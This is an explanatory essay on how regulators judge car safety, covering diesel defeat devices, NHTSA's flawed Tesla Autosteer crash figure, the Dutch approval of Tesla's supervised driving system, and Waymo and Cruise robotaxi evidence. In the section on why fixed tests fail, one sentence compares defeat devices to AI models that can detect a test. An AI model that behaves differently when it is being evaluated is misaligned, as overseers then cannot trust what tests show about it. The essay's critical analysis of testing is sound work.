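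Many of these cars could pass the test without recognising it. Transport & Environment's *Dieselgate continues* describes how their makers turned the emissions controls down at temperatures and in conditions outside those of the test. The official test takes place in a warm room, so a car whose controls work fully only in mild weather will pass it and then pollute for much of a northern European year. Makers defended these settings by citing the exception for protecting the engine.

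Carmakers could also tune cars for the test without breaking any rule. European test procedures left them some freedom over tyre pressure, brake adjustment and whether the alternator was running, all of which affect fuel consumption. Between 2001 and 2016 the average new car's official carbon dioxide emissions fell by almost 31 percent, but the ICCT estimated that emissions on the road fell by only 9 percent. In grams per kilometre, about two thirds of the official reduction did not occur on the road.

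Courts have since ruled much of the disputed tuning illegal. In December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that carmakers could not justify a defeat device by saying it prevents an engine from ageing or clogging up. In July 2022 it considered Volkswagen software that kept exhaust recirculation fully working only between 15 and 33°C. It held that a device cannot qualify for the engine-protection exception if it would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions. In March 2023 it added that EU law protects individual buyers, who must be able to claim compensation from the carmaker.

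In August 2025, the Court of Justice held that a manufacturer cannot escape liability for an illegal defeat device simply because an authority approved the vehicle or the device. Manufacturers therefore keep the legal risk after approval, which gives them a reason to care whether the approved product complies. Three months earlier, a German court had convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

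### The repairs

Europe's main technical fix was a road test, which became compulsory for new models in September 2017. The car carries portable equipment through city streets, country roads and motorways in real traffic, so software can't compare the drive with a fixed schedule. The first binding limit was 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, more than twice the laboratory limit of 80. The Commission had originally proposed 128. The limit for new models fell to 114.4 in 2020.

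By November 2018, 463 diesel types on sale in Germany had met the 168-milligram limit. Earlier diesels approved under the same generation of European standards had averaged about 450 milligrams on the road, and those from the generation before about 800. Most makers needed better exhaust treatment to pass, so at least some of the improvement was physical. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because it sets results from a known test against emissions in general driving. The road test excludes temperatures below minus 7°C and aggressive driving, and the European Court of Auditors warned that makers might tune cars to the conditions it covers.

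Cars already on the road improved much less. Carmakers recalled more than 10 million vehicles in the EU, mostly for software updates, but few test results were public. In one set of tests on nine updated cars, emissions on a motorway cycle fell by about 25 percent, to an average of 590 milligrams. In the United States, Volkswagen had to fix its cars properly or take them off the road.

The EU also rewrote its approval law. Regulation 2018/858, which applied from September 2020, lets the Commission test cars, order recalls, suspend approvals and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle. The Commission can fine a maker only if no member state has already done so, so a friendly government could block a Commission fine by imposing a small one first. The regulation also requires governments to test cars already on the market, but the minimum is low. Based on 2016 registrations, the Netherlands would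 have to check the emissions of only three cars a year. The Commission's research centre planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, slightly more than the EPA's average of 40 between 2009 and 2013.

Recognised outside groups may now run official checks too. This could be the most valuable change, since outside researchers caught Volkswagen, but portable equipment alone costs around €80,000, more than the ICCT paid for the whole West Virginia study. The Court of Auditors suggests using cheaper sensors to find suspicious cars, then fully testing the worst. That seems sensible, since a screening test only has to be accurate enough to pick out cars with very high emissions.

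In its reform plan, the European Commission said that it would tighten the standards for technical services and change how they were paid, but that makers could still choose among those their authority had designated. American prosecutors were stricter about the monitor who oversaw Volkswagen after its guilty plea. According to the plea agreement published by the Department of Justice, Volkswagen proposed three candidates, the government could reject them all, and the company could not employ the monitor's firm for at least two years afterwards. Who chooses and pays an auditor may well affect what the auditor reports, but the laboratory results show that changing this would not have been enough here.

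### Why fixed tests fail

A test that follows a fixed, public procedure shows how a product behaves during the test. Regulators want to know how it behaves the rest of the time, and the test is good evidence of that only if the product can't detect the test and the maker hasn't tuned it to the test conditions. Both assumptions get weaker as software controls more of a machine's behaviour. AI models that can detect a test present the same difficulty.

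Makers need to know what standard they have to meet, so publishing the limit and the range of conditions but leaving the particular test unpredictable is better than keeping the whole test secret. The European road test roughly follows this approach, and in January 2017 the Commission added a category of "surprise testing" to its guidance on defeat devices. Makers can still tune a product to the edges of a published range, so regulators also need to be free to test outside it.

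Regulators could also inspect the code. Contag and colleagues built a tool that searched 926 versions of engine software for comparisons with known test schedules and flagged potential defeat devices in 406 of them. This is far quicker than testing that many cars on rollers. However, the tool detects only Volkswagen's kind of device and would miss a simple timer like Fiat's. It also needs a copy of the software, and the team got many of its copies from car tuners. A regulator could demand the code from the maker, but would then have to check that it matched the code in the cars.

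## Tesla's safety statistics before US and Dutch regulators

Regulators responded to the diesel scandal partly by testing cars on real roads. Crash statistics go further by using data from customers' ordinary driving instead of a test. But the manufacturer collects that data, so a regulator that wants a crash rate has to get both the number of crashes and the miles driven from the company it is judging. In 2017 NHTSA used Tesla's records to report a large fall in crashes, but the records could not support that finding. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, did far more testing of its own before approving Tesla's supervised self-driving system in April 2026, but it has kept the results secret.

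### The 40 percent claim

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the car's driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's package of driver-assistance features, was on. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. Its closing report also stated that the cars' crash rate had fallen by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer, the feature that steers the car. Some cars came with Autosteer, and others received it later as a software update.

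NHTSA got this figure by comparing the rate of crashes that set off an airbag before and after Autosteer's installation. Its spreadsheet lists 86 crashes over 64.8 million miles before, or 1.33 per million, and 192 over 235.9 million miles after, or 0.81 per million. The published report gave only the rates, so outsiders could not check the division or work out how much of the fall might be chance. The "after" rate also covered all driving in cars that had Autosteer, whether or not the driver was using it, so even with accurate data the comparison could not show how safely Autosteer steers.

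News coverage did not convey these limits. Bloomberg's headline was "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes." Claims Journal reported that Tesla was still citing the figure in 2018, after a Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in California and its driver died.

Quality Control Systems, a Maryland data-analysis company that had criticised NHTSA before, asked for the underlying data in February 2017 and sued in June when none arrived. NHTSA then refused the request because disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm." The government released the data in November 2018, after a court ruling against NHTSA and 641 days after the request. The company published its analysis in 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*.

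NHTSA had asked Tesla for the mileage at which each car received Autosteer. Tesla supplied two odometer readings instead, the last one before installation and the first one after it, and for many cars one or both were blank. Nearly all of the 43,781 cars fall into four groups:

| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
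|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | None | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | None | 32 | 41.5 million |

Only the cars with two identical mileage readings have complete records. The cars whose two readings differed drove about 59 million miles between the readings, and NHTSA did not count those miles as driven either before or after Autosteer was installed. It treated the cars with only a later reading as if they had driven no miles before installation, and it assumed that the cars with neither reading had left the factory with Autosteer.

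### How missing miles can look like fewer crashes

Suppose 100 cars each drive 10,000 miles without a new feature and then 10,000 miles with it. The feature makes no difference, and two cars crash in each period, so both rates are 2 per million miles. But suppose the "before" mileage is missing for 40 of the cars. An analyst who enters zero for those cars but still counts every crash gets two crashes over 600,000 miles, or 3.3 per million. The "after" rate is still 2, so the feature appears to have cut the crash rate by 40 percent.

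In general, if a feature has no effect and a share *m* of the "before" miles is missing, the crash rate appears to fall by exactly *m*. The maker's product therefore looks more effective when more of its early mileage is unrecorded.

NHTSA made this mistake for 18 of its 86 "before" crashes, which happened in cars for which it had counted no "before" miles. Leaving out those 18 crashes reduces the "before" rate to 1.05 per million miles and the apparent improvement to 22 percent. The 59 million uncounted miles could account for the remaining improvement. If half of them belonged to each period, both rates would be about 0.72 per million miles and there would be no improvement.

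Nobody outside Tesla knows how many of the unrecorded miles were driven before Autosteer was installed and how many after. Quality Control Systems found that the gaps in the mileage data were concentrated in cars with very few recorded "before" miles, which suggests that NHTSA undercounted the early driving more than the later driving. The data are compatible with Autosteer having prevented some crashes, caused some, or made no difference.

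### The 59 percent rise

Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, airbag crashes rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, an increase of 59 percent. Concluding from this that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous would repeat NHTSA's mistake of reading too much into the spreadsheet.

One problem is the small number of crashes, 32 before and 64 after. If crashes occur independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of about 4 percent to one of about 140 percent. In a regression by Quality Control Systems, the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times higher with Autosteer. But in the same regression, cars were less likely to crash the further they drove, a result strange enough to cast doubt on the data. Quality Control Systems suggests that cars may have driven less because they were being repaired after a crash, and says it can't judge whether the data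 are trustworthy.

The sample covers 13 percent of the cars, and it isn't clear why those cars have complete records when the others don't. A car wrecked before Autosteer became available could never receive it, so the data may leave out that car and its crash. This would make the crash rate before Autosteer too low and exaggerate the rise afterward. But some of the early miles predate automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, and this should make Autosteer look better than it is.

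NHTSA could have asked for better data. Tesla had sold the same models without Autopilot, and those cars would have made a natural control group over the same years. If Tesla had the mileage at each crash, NHTSA could also have properly analyzed how far cars went without crashing. Insurance records offer some independent evidence. A 2018 Highway Loss Data Institute study, cited by Quality Control Systems, found 13 percent fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property. These findings are consistent with a modest benefit, far smaller than 40 percent.

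### NHTSA's response

NHTSA had begun to back away from the 40 percent claim before it released the data. In May 2018 it called its comparison "cursory" and said it had not assessed whether Autosteer worked or whether it was on during the crashes. When the reanalysis came out the following February, the agency said it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. Tesla objected that the reanalysis covered only about 1 percent of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot. That objection also applies to the 40 percent claim, which came from the same data.

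Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Claims Journal that the episode was "not scandalous." He thought an overworked agency had done a rough calculation that became more important than anyone intended. Niedermeyer (2019) was much harsher in *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, asking whether NHTSA had been incompetent or had colluded with Tesla.

Smith's explanation seems more likely, since there is no evidence that Tesla asked for the calculation or shaped it. NHTSA's dependence on Tesla for the mileage only partly explains the error, because the blank cells were in the agency's own spreadsheet and anyone who looked at them could have seen the problem. The secrecy did more lasting damage than the arithmetic, because it kept outsiders from finding an elementary error for almost two years.

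In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's collection of safety data on automated vehicles.

### What RDW approved

On 10 April 2026 RDW approved Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised*. Europe requires type approval, so Tesla could not offer the system to Dutch customers before then. The approval falls under a United Nations regulation for driver control assistance systems, according to Electrek (2026).

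The person in the driver's seat is still legally the driver. The car can steer, brake and change lanes with the driver's hands off the wheel, but RDW requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. Sensors monitor the driver's eyes and check whether their hands are free. The car warns an inattentive driver and, if the inattention continues, temporarily locks them out of the system.

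RDW published its fullest account of the evidence, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, in June. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and compared test vehicles that had the system with the newest Teslas that did not. Its staff checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the company's statistics.

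This is a much more serious effort than NHTSA's in 2017. Comparing new Teslas with other new Teslas avoids crediting the software with the benefits of a newer car. But 1.8 million kilometres is only about 1.1 million miles. NHTSA's old data showed 0.8 airbag crashes per million miles, a rate at which one would expect about one such crash over that distance, so RDW cannot have learned much about serious crashes from those kilometres. Its conclusion must rest mainly on the test runs and on less serious events.

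RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas equipped with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents." The old American rate would imply roughly 12 airbag crashes over that distance. Dutch roads and newer cars may be much safer, or "relevant" may exclude crashes that RDW didn't blame on the system. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of the term. But RDW has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, which should produce better evidence over time.

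In April RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", citing its strict driver monitoring. In June it weakened this to "at least as safe." RDW gave no figures for either claim, as Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* pointed out in August. Both times RDW compared the system with other driver assistance, and it did not claim that the system drives better than a person.

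### Comparing a supervised system with human drivers

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and other company leaders have cited statistics that supposedly show Tesla's driver-assistance system to be up to ten times safer than human drivers. But a person supervises the system on every mile, so the statistics measure the combined safety of the driver and the system.

A system can crash far less often with a supervising driver than it would alone. Suppose it would cause 20 crashes per million miles if nobody intervened, and attentive drivers prevent 95 percent of them, leaving one. If people driving without the system have two crashes per million miles, the supervised car crashes half as often as they do, but the unsupervised car would crash ten times as often. Data from supervised driving would look excellent, and the higher crash rate would appear only once the driver was removed.

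The supervised record is still useful to a regulator approving driver assistance, which has to judge whether an assisted driver is safer than an unassisted one. But the answer depends on who is supervising. Professional test drivers know the system's weaknesses and probably catch its errors sooner than an ordinary owner who has got used to trusting it. Finland's transport agency told Reuters that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but it questioned whether drivers could safely retake control after a sudden mistake. That concern would become more important if the system's reliability made drivers less attentive.

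### Tesla's own figures in Europe

In May 2026 Reuters examined the American statistics that Tesla publishes about the system. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers it consulted said the statistics amounted to misleading marketing, according to Carrier Management (2026). Tesla compared its airbag crashes with an American crash rate that included much milder accidents. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features.

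Tesla also decided which crashes to count. It included those that happened while the system was on or within five seconds after it was switched off, whereas American rules require makers to report crashes up to 30 seconds after, as Reuters noted. If a driver takes over because the system is making a mistake and crashes six seconds later, Tesla leaves the crash out, which makes its figures look better.

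According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026), Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety report in November 2024 and claimed that more use of the system "leads to safer roads." After the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager told Swedish officials in slides that cars using the system travelled more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that it could have saved 32,000 lives. The estimate of lives saved depends on replacing every American vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, with a Tesla that really is seven times safer.

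RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and had validated the data Tesla collected during testing. It did not say whether it had assessed the American figures. Two days after the report, RDW denied that Tesla had provided misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Gore-Langton's *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026) reported that the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval.

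Norway's road authority has given RDW's position some independent support. It reviewed data that the Dutch had shared and said they differed from what Tesla publishes. It has also told drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than the data regulators have. This suggests that RDW worked from better evidence than the slides. RDW itself says that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, which would be a good reason to ignore American statistics whether or not they favor Tesla.

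The slides may have had more influence in Greece, where a regulator explained the country's plan to approve the system by citing data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a large drop in accidents. The Greek ministry would not say whether the data were Tesla's.

Tesla also produced a European study, which it said it had shared with EU regulators in April. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that the study compared Tesla's professional engineering drivers using the system with all Teslas driven by ordinary European owners. The professionals had driven at most hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted horn honking, indicator use, hard braking and similar behaviour.

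The seven researchers who reviewed the study for Reuters thought hard braking might help predict crashes, but honking and indicator use were poor predictors. They also said the study had no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. RDW's comparison sounds broadly similar, but RDW has published too little for outsiders to tell whether it had the same weaknesses.

### Pressure on the Dutch review

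Reuters also obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. In November 2024 a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical" and that Tesla's leadership would measure the regulator's goodwill by whether it met the date. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes a later dispute over fees. Carmakers in Europe pay for the regulator's work, and in April 2025 RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months. Tesla called the cost extremely high and said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the regulator might "adjust or reduce the required effort."

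RDW made other concessions. Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an RDW inspector attending in person, and RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee replied that the agency didn't want to go too deeply into technical details and did not question the company's process. This is worrying because an update can change how an approved car drives.

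Five experts on automated vehicle regulation reviewed the emails for Reuters and raised concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW responded that contact with a manufacturer is routine during an assessment and doesn't compromise its independence.

These emails come closer than any other evidence about Tesla and its regulators to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because they show what the company wanted and what it did to get it. They also show that RDW gave way on some points. But customers of any regulator dispute bills and ask for less paperwork, and RDW took more than 18 months to decide, longer than one would expect if it had simply done as Tesla asked. The evidence doesn't establish whether the concessions made the review worse. The test results would help settle that, but RDW won't release them.

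In April 2025 a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document and said Tesla could provide no more information until the matter was clear. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Regulators in six other European countries also told Reuters that they could not share their data. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, saw no reason RDW could not publish its tests and Tesla's performance in them.

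In April, RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told the public, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively" (quoted in Mannes and Kirkham, 2026, *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*). RDW may well deserve that trust, but NHTSA also had the data behind its 40 percent figure, and that figure did not hold up once someone outside the agency could examine the spreadsheet.

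### From one country to the whole EU

EU rules currently let hands-free systems operate only on motorways, so Tesla needed an exemption to use its system in cities. The Dutch approval started the EU's procedure for new technologies that don't fit its rules, according to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026). Ford earlier used an exemption to get its hands-free motorway system approved.

Under this procedure, one national authority assesses the technology and grants a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. Other countries can choose whether to recognise it. The first authority then applies to the European Commission, and the member states vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. The vote passes if 55 percent of the states, or 15 of the 27, vote yes and together represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The approval then becomes valid everywhere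 in the EU, including in countries that voted no.

The vote is a check on the Dutch decision because governments with no stake in it can reject it. It is a weaker check on the evidence, since other regulators are relying heavily on RDW's research. If they mostly review the same tests, 15 votes in favour provide much less assurance than 15 separate assessments would.

Some countries raised objections. In July France said it would not approve the system as it stood because of speeding and inadequate driver monitoring. In September a Belgian safety group found that the system often misread speed limits. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because regulators were concerned about the old name.

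The committee had discussed the application at two meetings without voting. Its next meeting moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December 2026, and the draft agenda listed a possible vote for the first time. *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December by the European Transport Safety Council, a watchdog group, also described the vote as only a possibility.

On 4 December France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said that the country would vote in favour. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *테슬라 FSD, 프랑스가 7월 거부 뒤 12월 찬성 선회…EU 승인까지 2개국 남았다*, counted 13 supporting states after France's change, two short of the required number and also short of the population threshold. The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The software that the member states approve may therefore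 differ from the software that RDW spent 18 months testing, and someone will have to check the changes.

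## Robotaxi companies' evidence that they are safer than human drivers

Tesla's figures mixed the car's driving with that of the person supervising it. Robotaxis largely avoid this problem because nobody sits in the driver's seat. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary with the most driverless miles on American roads, also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can recalculate its crash rate, the kind of calculation NHTSA got wrong for Autosteer. This is probably the strongest evidence any company has produced that its automation outperforms people, though Waymo still supplies much of that evidence itself.

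### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties. It takes the human crashes from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Its published percentages imply roughly these counts:

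| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |

The intervals assume that crashes occur independently and do not account for error in the human benchmark. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people inside or outside its cars.

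The methods come from papers by Waymo's own researchers, so the company paid for them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, is the most recent one Waymo cites. It covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest improvement was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99).

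Insurance claims are a useful second measure because they don't depend on anyone calling the police. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied claims over 25.3 million miles. They found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than in the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference. The injury figure is less certain because it is based on only two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

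Three of the six people who wrote Swiss Re's earlier study with Waymo, which covered 3.8 million miles, also co-wrote Waymo's crash papers, so Swiss Re's involvement doesn't make this evidence independent.

### What outsiders can check

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. Waymo publishes the federal report number of each crash it counts, along with its mileage by city and by smaller areas, so anyone can recount the crashes and redo the weighting by location.

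No federal rule requires companies to report mileage, so outsiders have to take Waymo's mileage figure on trust. Researchers can't calculate meaningful crash rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their mileage, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported.

The count of serious injuries has a smaller weakness. Waymo confirms these injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Only three serious-injury crashes are confirmed, so a few unknowns could change the result somewhat, but five more confirmed crashes would still leave a reduction of 86 percent.

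Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence Waymo uses to decide whether to release new software. Before each release, the company judges whether its cars are safe enough through a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It says its crash statistics aren't meant to show that the cars are safe enough.

### The insurers' reanalysis

At the start of 2026, Waymo and its partners had done most of the analysis of its cars' safety. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answered "We Don't Know". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the public data were already enough to answer the question for Waymo, but it quoted a defender of the company who conceded that "It'd be more credible if it didn't come from Waymo".

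In July the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, released its own analysis, *Rise of the machines*. Robotaxi companies report scrapes that a human driver would not, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narrative of each crash reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, without taking into account the car's expensive sensors or company branding.

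They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent interval 60 to 75). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. They excluded 308 of the 372 reported crashes of driverless Waymos, and counting all 372 would make Waymo's rate nearly twice the human rate. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 crashes. But the federal data record police involvement in only 16 percent of the crashes they excluded across all companies. Adding back the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes would still leave its rate about 44 percent below the human rate.

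A more awkward problem is that the companies write the narratives, and nearly all of them contain redactions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used an AI model to classify the same kind of report. The recorded point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the narrative. When an airbag had deployed, at least 18 percent of the narratives did not mention it. Teoh and colleagues avoided this last problem by counting every crash for which the company had recorded an airbag deployment.

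Jang also examined the effect of empty cars, since a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside who could be injured. About 28 percent of the driverless crashes in Jang's sample injured someone, compared with 66 percent of human drivers' crashes. The share was 44 percent for occupied robotaxis, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of Waymo's advantage.

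In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". IIHS has some connection to Waymo, whose safety page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". There is no sign that this affected the study, in which IIHS also criticised the federal data and warned that the results may not apply to other companies or cities.

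### The San Francisco benchmark

IIHS found that Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. Waymo, by contrast, reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90 percent. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, but much of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark. These are the rates at which each says human drivers have injury crashes, per million miles:

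| City | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without its correction for unreported crashes | IIHS's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Waymo assumes that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, and it raises the human crash rate accordingly. IIHS leaves the human rate unadjusted and removes minor robotaxi crashes instead. Without Waymo's correction, the two human benchmarks are almost identical for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is still more than three times IIHS's.

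Geography is the most likely reason. IIHS averaged over the whole urbanised area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving. Crashes are more common per mile on dense streets, so Waymo's approach is probably fairer. Using IIHS's figure for San Francisco instead, corrected for unreported crashes, lowers Waymo's reduction there from 90 percent to about 64 percent. Waymo has published the data needed to test its weighting, and an independent test would be worthwhile.

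### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Waymo doesn't yet claim a reduction in deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough. If human drivers cause deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, a machine has to drive about 3/*r* miles without causing a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it is safer. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, who popularised this calculation in 2016, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a distance of about 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would reduce the distance to 224 million miles.

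Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, it would have passed the required 275 million miles about a week into July 2026. But the 3/*r* rule applies only to a record with no deaths, whoever caused them. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another vehicle. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

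National death rates are also a poor benchmark for driving on city streets. In IIHS's data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, so even a record that good would only suggest that the fleet is safer. Waymo's much larger sample of injury and airbag-deployment crashes is better evidence, if whatever prevents those crashes also prevents deaths.

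### Software updates and pooled miles

All of these calculations treat Waymo's miles as the work of a single, unchanging driver, but the company has updated its software and hardware many times. More than a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026, while IIHS's data end in 2024. Waymo combines data from different releases because analysing each one separately would leave too few crashes, and researchers have long done the same for other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking.

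Pooling data across software releases is a reasonable way to judge the whole programme but a poor way to catch a bad update. Suppose a new release doubles the rate of airbag crashes over its first 10 million miles. Waymo would have about six of these crashes instead of three, and its overall rate would rise only from 0.29 to 0.30 per million miles. Someone who looked only at the new release might still miss the problem, because a release as safe as the old one would have about a 7 percent chance of six or more such crashes over the same distance.

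Waymo's published comparison is also weak evidence about safety on freeways or in northern winters, because it covers surface streets in cities without much snow. A regulator deciding whether to approve a new release or a new city has to rely mainly on the company's tests and safety case.

### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet to the kerb.

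Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the rest from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full recording, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some of the meetings. The employees knew about the dragging and didn't mention it.

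The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company later paid $112,500 to the California commission that licenses robotaxi passenger services and $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports. It also paid $500,000 in a deal with federal prosecutors after admitting it had filed a false report. The injured pedestrian received a settlement of about $10 million, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, according to Bloomberg.

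The false report was one of the mandatory crash reports that the robotaxi statistics depend on. These reports are much better than voluntary disclosure because a company that lies in them risks prosecution, but the company still decides what to write. Regulators found out about the dragging because there was a video and more than one agency was asking questions. They might not have discovered a false report about a less dramatic crash.

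Crash statistics wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Teoh and colleagues counted 38 crashes involving driverless Cruise cars in 2023 that a person might have reported to the police, compared with 16 for Waymo. They didn't have Cruise's mileage, so they couldn't tell which company had the higher crash rate. Even a low average crash rate wouldn't have shown whether the car could detect a person trapped beneath it.

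The regulators in this case were uninformed but showed little sign of capture. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of learning what had happened, which hurt the company far more than the roughly $2 million in fines.

### Who can keep a robotaxi off the road

California had that power. Federal self-certification involves no advance approval, and each state decides whether to require a permit. California requires one, while Arizona asks mainly for a written statement that the vehicle meets its requirements.

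The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in Congress in February 2026, would require makers of automated driving systems to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. It would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels. An industry group representing Waymo has pushed for the bill, and unions have opposed it, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported.

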